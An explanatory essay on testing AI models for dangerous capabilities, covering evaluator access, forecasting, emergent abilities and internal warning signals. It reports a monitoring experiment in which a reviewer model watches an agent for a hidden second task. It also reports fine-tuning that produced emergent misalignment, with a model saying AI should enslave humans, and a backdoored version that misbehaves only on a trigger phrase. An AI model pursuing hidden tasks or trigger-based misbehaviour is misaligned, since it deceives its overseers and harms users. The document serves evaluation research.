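Evaluators can make up for missing tests with more access, but outsiders then find their conclusions harder to check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access and examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of records they cannot see, whereas they could rerun a public test suite themselves.

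### Old models in new studies

A current test is of limited use if people run it on old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is in academic research. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 met their criteria for a paper that evaluates such models.

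They then compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers in the main analysis, the median gap was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizons METR put at one hour and a little over five hours. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones is growing by about 4 points a year.

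The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Gringras and Salahshoor inferred most of the evaluation dates, because only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave one. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main result. Researchers who record their dates may be more careful about choosing recent models, so the gap for the whole literature could lie between these two figures.

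Age is only part of the problem, because some researchers also test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available. Many leave out details that affect performance. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts said whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor might read that AI fails at diagnosis when the study tested a small model without reasoning or internet search.

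Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they do not claim that the findings are wrong. They also cannot say why researchers chose older models, though cost, access and slow publication are plausible reasons. The papers cover fields such as medicine, law and education, so the result does not show how dated the safety tests at METR or a frontier developer are. It is more relevant to regulators who rely on published research to decide which capabilities to test, because they would tend to notice a capability late even if a suitable test already existed.

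Part of this lag is easy to fix. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and how. They also want funders to provide access to current models. An automated compliance tool could also rerun a study's questions whenever a developer releases a new model, if the researchers have published the questions and scoring rules.

### Whether AI can write the tests

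If AI could build test suites, evaluators might produce tests faster as models improve. For its November report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, and METR staff scored the designs.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The two accounts are compatible if a design could clear the bar without being one METR would use. Together they suggest that models could not yet replace METR's designers, but were getting closer.

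METR had only a few tasks that required this kind of judgement, so it is hard to say how quickly models will improve at it. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators need a similar skill to decide whether a proposed test is good, since there is no answer key for that either.

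AI is already useful for producing variations on a test that people have chosen. For example, a language model wrote fictional jobs for the Systemic Risk Index, which gave the researchers much more material, but it did not choose the risks or decide how much each should count.

Models can also produce some tasks that are too hard for them to solve. For example, a model could hide a subtle flaw in a million lines of code and record where it is. Hiding the flaw may take minutes, while finding it could take an expert weeks. Scoring is automatic because the evaluator knows the answer, and the test could be made harder with little extra effort by using larger programs and subtler flaws. People would still have to check that the program has no easier flaw and that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to real ones. Models might also recognise mass-produced tasks as tests more easily than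 they would recognise tests drawn from real work.

Automated auditing, in which one model examines another's behaviour, divides the work in a similar way. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent worked on a task while another model reviewed its actions for signs that the agent was also pursuing a different task. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. Developers can upgrade the reviewer whenever a better model appears, which is faster than writing a new test suite. But in this experiment, the researchers had already decided that the reviewer should look for a hidden second task.

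Speeding up only part of the work has limits. A suite might take evaluators 12 months to build, with seven spent writing and debugging tasks and five spent choosing what to measure and timing people. If AI did the writing and debugging instantly, the suite would still take five months. The horizon would grow about 2.6 times in that period, far less than the 10 times it would grow in 12 months.

Choosing what to test will probably be harder to automate than writing the tasks. A model given a thousand hacking exercises can produce another thousand, and an evaluator can discard the ones that don't work. But none of those exercises will measure the risk that agents will start passing messages to one another through an abandoned wiki. A model might suggest that possibility along with hundreds of others, but someone would have to decide which ones to spend months building tests for, before any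 of them had happened.

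## Whether dangerous capabilities can be foreseen well enough to test for

Choosing tests before anything has gone wrong requires a forecast. Evaluators may need to predict when a known capability will reach a given level, whether a new one will appear, or what harm will result once models have a capability. Forecasters can be good at one of these and bad at another.

In the water plant example, evaluators already know that models can hack and are getting better at it. If they are unsure only whether a model will be able to take over the control network in 2027 or 2029, they can write the tasks now. If they get the date wrong, they will waste some money or lose some headroom. But they can't write tasks for an ability that nobody has thought of. If a model could work out an operator's password from the hum of the control-room equipment, no hacking suite would contain a task for it, however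 accurate the forecasts of hacking skill were.

Evaluators can use nearly the same test tasks whatever attackers would do inside the network, since demanding a ransom and poisoning the water both begin with the same break-in. But evaluators should raise the alarm at a lower score if they expect poisoning than if they expect a ransom demand.

| What evaluators must foresee | What they need to build the test | What a mistake costs |
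|---|---|---|
| When a known capability reaches a given level | A range of dates, and tasks hard enough to cover it | The suite saturates early, or someone pays for it too soon |
| Whether a new capability will appear | A description specific enough to write tasks from | There is no test |
| What harm will follow | An idea of who could cause harm, where, and how much | The alarm level is wrong, or evaluators test in the wrong place |

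### How good the forecasts of timing have been

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December, and she went higher because progress might have sped up.

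Seven weeks later she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

If the 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is accurate, the January forecast was excellent and the March correction was a mistake.

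The numbers come from different tasks, though. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of the roughly 230 tasks in its older suite took people more than 30 hours, so that suite could not have confirmed a horizon of 40 hours, let alone 100. The November figure comes from new, harder tasks, and an hour of human work on those may differ in difficulty for a model from an hour on the old ones. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 68 hours by the November report. Either 12 hours was too high, which its very wide confidence interval allows, or the new tasks are harder hour for hour. Comparing the same models on both sets of tasks would help show which.

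It is also uncertain how long the tasks really take people. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for the older horizons applies to the new tasks too, 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours, a wider range than Cotra's 15 to 40. Her forecast may have been good, but nobody can score it very precisely.

Test designers can tolerate errors of this size. A suite designed for Cotra's 80th percentile needs tasks only 1.7 times as long as those in a suite designed for her median. Even 100 hours is about four times her median, or seven months of progress at the current rate. Evaluators can cover that gap by including tasks longer than the median forecast calls for, if they have the resources to build them.

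Cotra raises a problem that headroom doesn't solve. Very long projects often consist of shorter pieces that different people can do, so an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to keep going on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. If hacking campaigns are similar, a model could go from attacks that take a skilled person two weeks to attacks that take a year without the gradual climb a forecaster would expect.

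Forecasts of benchmark scores have also done fairly well. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They tested six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models and chose one that uses a model's release date to predict how people will rate its answers against those of other models, then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had worried it might be too low, because their method ignored gains from letting models work longer on each problem.

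They used the same method for a hacking benchmark, Cybench, which is closer to what a dangerous-capability evaluation measures. But in each case the forecasters had earlier scores to extend. Without a test there are no earlier scores, so this kind of forecasting helps evaluators more with replacing a test than with writing the first one.

Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations included expert forecasts of when models would do well on its tests of skills such as persuasion, hacking and self-proliferation. To score those forecasts fairly, someone would have to run later models on the same tasks, under similar conditions, and publish the results. High scores on other hacking tests would not settle whether the forecasts were right, for the same reason that METR's new tasks do not settle Cotra's forecast.

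### When forecasters have no agreed measure

Forecasts of automated AI research, which is on the EU Code's list of capabilities, have been much less stable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that one of their own forecasts was far off. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues think implies a factor of 1.7.

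They responded by making their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given even odds that AI could replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Now all of them think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

The old forecast may have missed by less than it seems. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If the true figure was near 1.3, the old forecast would look much better.

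Lifland and colleagues also calculate that a factor of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that members of the same group published in 2025. Naam thinks the scenario was far too fast. He compares it with the work that OpenAI's models do inside the company, and finds that the tasks the models complete 80% of the time are 111 times shorter than the scenario implies. Both could be right, because one comparison is about the overall pace of research and the other is about the length of messy tasks that a model can finish reliably. But a regulator deciding whether to hurry would draw opposite conclusions from them.

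Capabilities are even harder to forecast when they are loosely defined. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. Rewording the question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They conclude that AI forecasting is still immature, partly because too few forecast dates have passed for anyone to check how reliable forecasters are.

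Evaluators can avoid some of this by writing the test before asking for forecasts. People can check a forecast of when a model will pass a specific set of 40 tasks, but if the forecast is of when AI will "automate research", they end up arguing about what that meant.

Forecasting works less well for abilities that depend on judgement, where METR expects trends to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America. Evaluators who want to measure manipulation or research judgement should therefore not rely on forecasts of when those abilities will emerge.

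### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Extending a trend can't predict an ability that goes from absent to strong in one step. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities do this. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected many examples, including arithmetic with several digits. Small models scored close to zero or no better than guessing. Past a certain size, scores rose sharply, which extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted.

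Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An addition problem normally counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, its chance of getting them all right stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic mostly became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large benchmark collection appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

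The same arithmetic applies to an attack with several steps. Suppose breaking into the water plant takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of success at each, and one failure ends the attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model whose success rate at each step of an attack rose from 70% to 90% would go from almost never breaking in to succeeding a third of the time. Testing the individual steps would have let evaluators foresee this increase, which would seem sudden if they tested only complete attacks.

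The jump is still real, because only complete attacks affect the people who drink the water. Evaluators therefore need the score with no partial credit to measure how dangerous a model is, and the scores for individual steps to get a warning. They can score the steps only for a route they have thought of. A real attacker could also retry a failed step, which would make the danger arrive earlier than the table suggests.

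Partial credit doesn't make every test predictable either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) looks at multiple-choice tests and traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, and the most likely wrong answer started at 25%. The model now gets the question right if that wrong answer rises to 28%, but still gets it wrong if it rises to 35%. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change as well.

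This matters for WMDP, the Systemic Risk Index's test of weapons-related knowledge, because it is multiple-choice. It is quick to run and easy to automate, but its scores may be harder to forecast than the knowledge they are supposed to measure.

In 2024, Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear in weaker models than usual. They used the results to estimate when the ability would appear without that training. In some cases, they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability, but developers have often increased computation by more than that between generations. The researchers also had to know which task to train on. For a dangerous task, the extra training could itself create a dangerous model.

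### An early warning from inside the model

Another way to get early warning of a capability is to look for changes inside a model during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this with very small models and one simple ability, induction. Induction is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For example, if the text has mentioned "Professor Okafor" and "Professor" appears again, the model predicts "Okafor".

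Earlier research had found that a simpler mechanism forms first, in which part of the network looks back at the previous word. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared in all of them, between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The simpler mechanism appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, which gave notice of about 15% of training. The model's overall prediction error ranked the runs just as accurately but gave only about 50 steps of notice.

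Howe used half of the runs to set a forecasting rule and the other half to check it, then tried it on new kinds of runs. The rule gave a range of steps within which the ability should first appear in about 90% of runs.

| Runs | Arrivals inside the forecast range |
|---|---|
| Same setup, runs held back for checking | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model and less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
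| A new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The rule needed revising because a fixed number of steps doesn't work when training speeds up or slows down. Halving the learning rate (how far each step changes the network) more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability's arrival. The alarm's relative timing stayed nearly constant, at about 84% of the way to the point when the ability appeared.

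To test for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The simple alarm did not go off for these networks. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful even without induction, and the simple alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. An alarm that also required an early change in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms in the study's 33 networks that could not learn induction. With 33 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

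Howe states that the method's usefulness for frontier models is "not established". Nobody knows the internal precursor of most dangerous capabilities, and a frontier developer usually has one large training run, not 30, and no blocked copies to check for false alarms. Frontier developers also change their training methods often. In separate experiments on networks that generalise long after memorising their training data, a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms stopped giving useful warnings when the training method changed.

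Even a perfect version of the method would give limited notice. If a capability were going to arrive on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would sound around day 51. Nine days is enough to pause the run or prepare an existing test suite, but not enough to write a good one. The method would therefore make tests built in advance more useful, but would do little for people who had planned to wait before building them.

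### What people will do with a capability

Test designers have to guess who will use a capability, which influences what they measure. A test suite designed with low-skilled criminals in mind measures whether a model can replace a skilled hacker. But the main users may turn out to be skilled hackers who want to attack a thousand companies instead of one. They would care most about the cost of each attack, which a model could cut by 90% without solving any more of the test tasks.

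Evaluators can guard against a wrong guess by recording more than they currently need. If they keep the time, cost and number of attempts for every run, they can rescore old results when a new kind of misuse appears, without rerunning the models, some of which may no longer be available.

Predicting where harm will happen can be as hard as predicting capabilities. Better forecasts of hacking scores would not have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, in which models caused harm while they were being tested.

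### Emergent misalignment

Models can also misbehave in ways that no user wanted. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary programming help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

On eight selected questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task had produced bad behaviour across many unrelated ones.

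When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not have this effect. One plausible explanation is that deceiving people who trusted it taught the model something about its own character that helping a teacher did not.

This is useful evidence about foresight because the researchers had not predicted the effect and found it while studying something else. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results very surprising. A panel of experts choosing tests in 2024 would probably have put a test for this effect near the bottom of its list, if it had included one at all.

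Some existing tests would have picked up a change. The model did worse on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular falsehoods, but a developer could easily have attributed that to a loss of accuracy. The model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test like AgentHarm, which counts refusals, would have shown little. Tests of hacking or biology would have missed the problem because they measure what a model can do. The questionnaire on power and self-preservation in the Systemic Risk Index would have been more likely to catch it, since the model's hostile answers were often about those subjects.

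A developer would also have needed a reason to run such a test, since someone who has just trained a model on code will naturally check its coding. Developers should therefore repeat a broad set of open questions after every round of training, however narrow. Even if a model misbehaved in only 5% of its answers, 50 questions would produce at least one bad answer 92% of the time. The questions can be ordinary, and the people writing them don't have to know what might cause the misbehavior.

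This check can miss misbehavior that depends on a hidden trigger. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It misbehaved when the phrase was present and seemed almost normal otherwise, so someone who did not know the phrase could have asked hundreds of questions without noticing a problem.

### What evaluators can prepare in advance

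The skills easiest to test for in advance are specific ones that models already partly have and whose results software can check, such as hacking, copying a model's weights or completing long programming tasks. Evaluators can write harder tests of these skills now, score the individual steps as well as the whole task, and leave at least a fourfold margin for forecast error. They should expect to be wrong by several months about when models will gain a skill.

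They can also write tests for manipulation or research judgement, but they have less evidence about how soon they will need them. It makes sense to start writing these earlier, because a forecast that can move by more than a year within three months is a poor reason to wait.

Broad checks of behaviour take few enough resources that people can prepare them without any forecast. They would identify a new danger less precisely than a purpose-built test, and people would have to read the unusual answers to work out what had gone wrong. Alarms based on a model's internal mechanisms should remain in research for now.

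Evaluators can't write a test for an ability that nobody has described. But developers can keep old versions of their models and complete records of what those models did. Once someone describes the ability, evaluators can test the stored versions to find out when it first appeared. Anthropic traced its own incidents through old records in much the same way. The test would still come after the capability, but evaluators would know how late it was and which released models to worry about.
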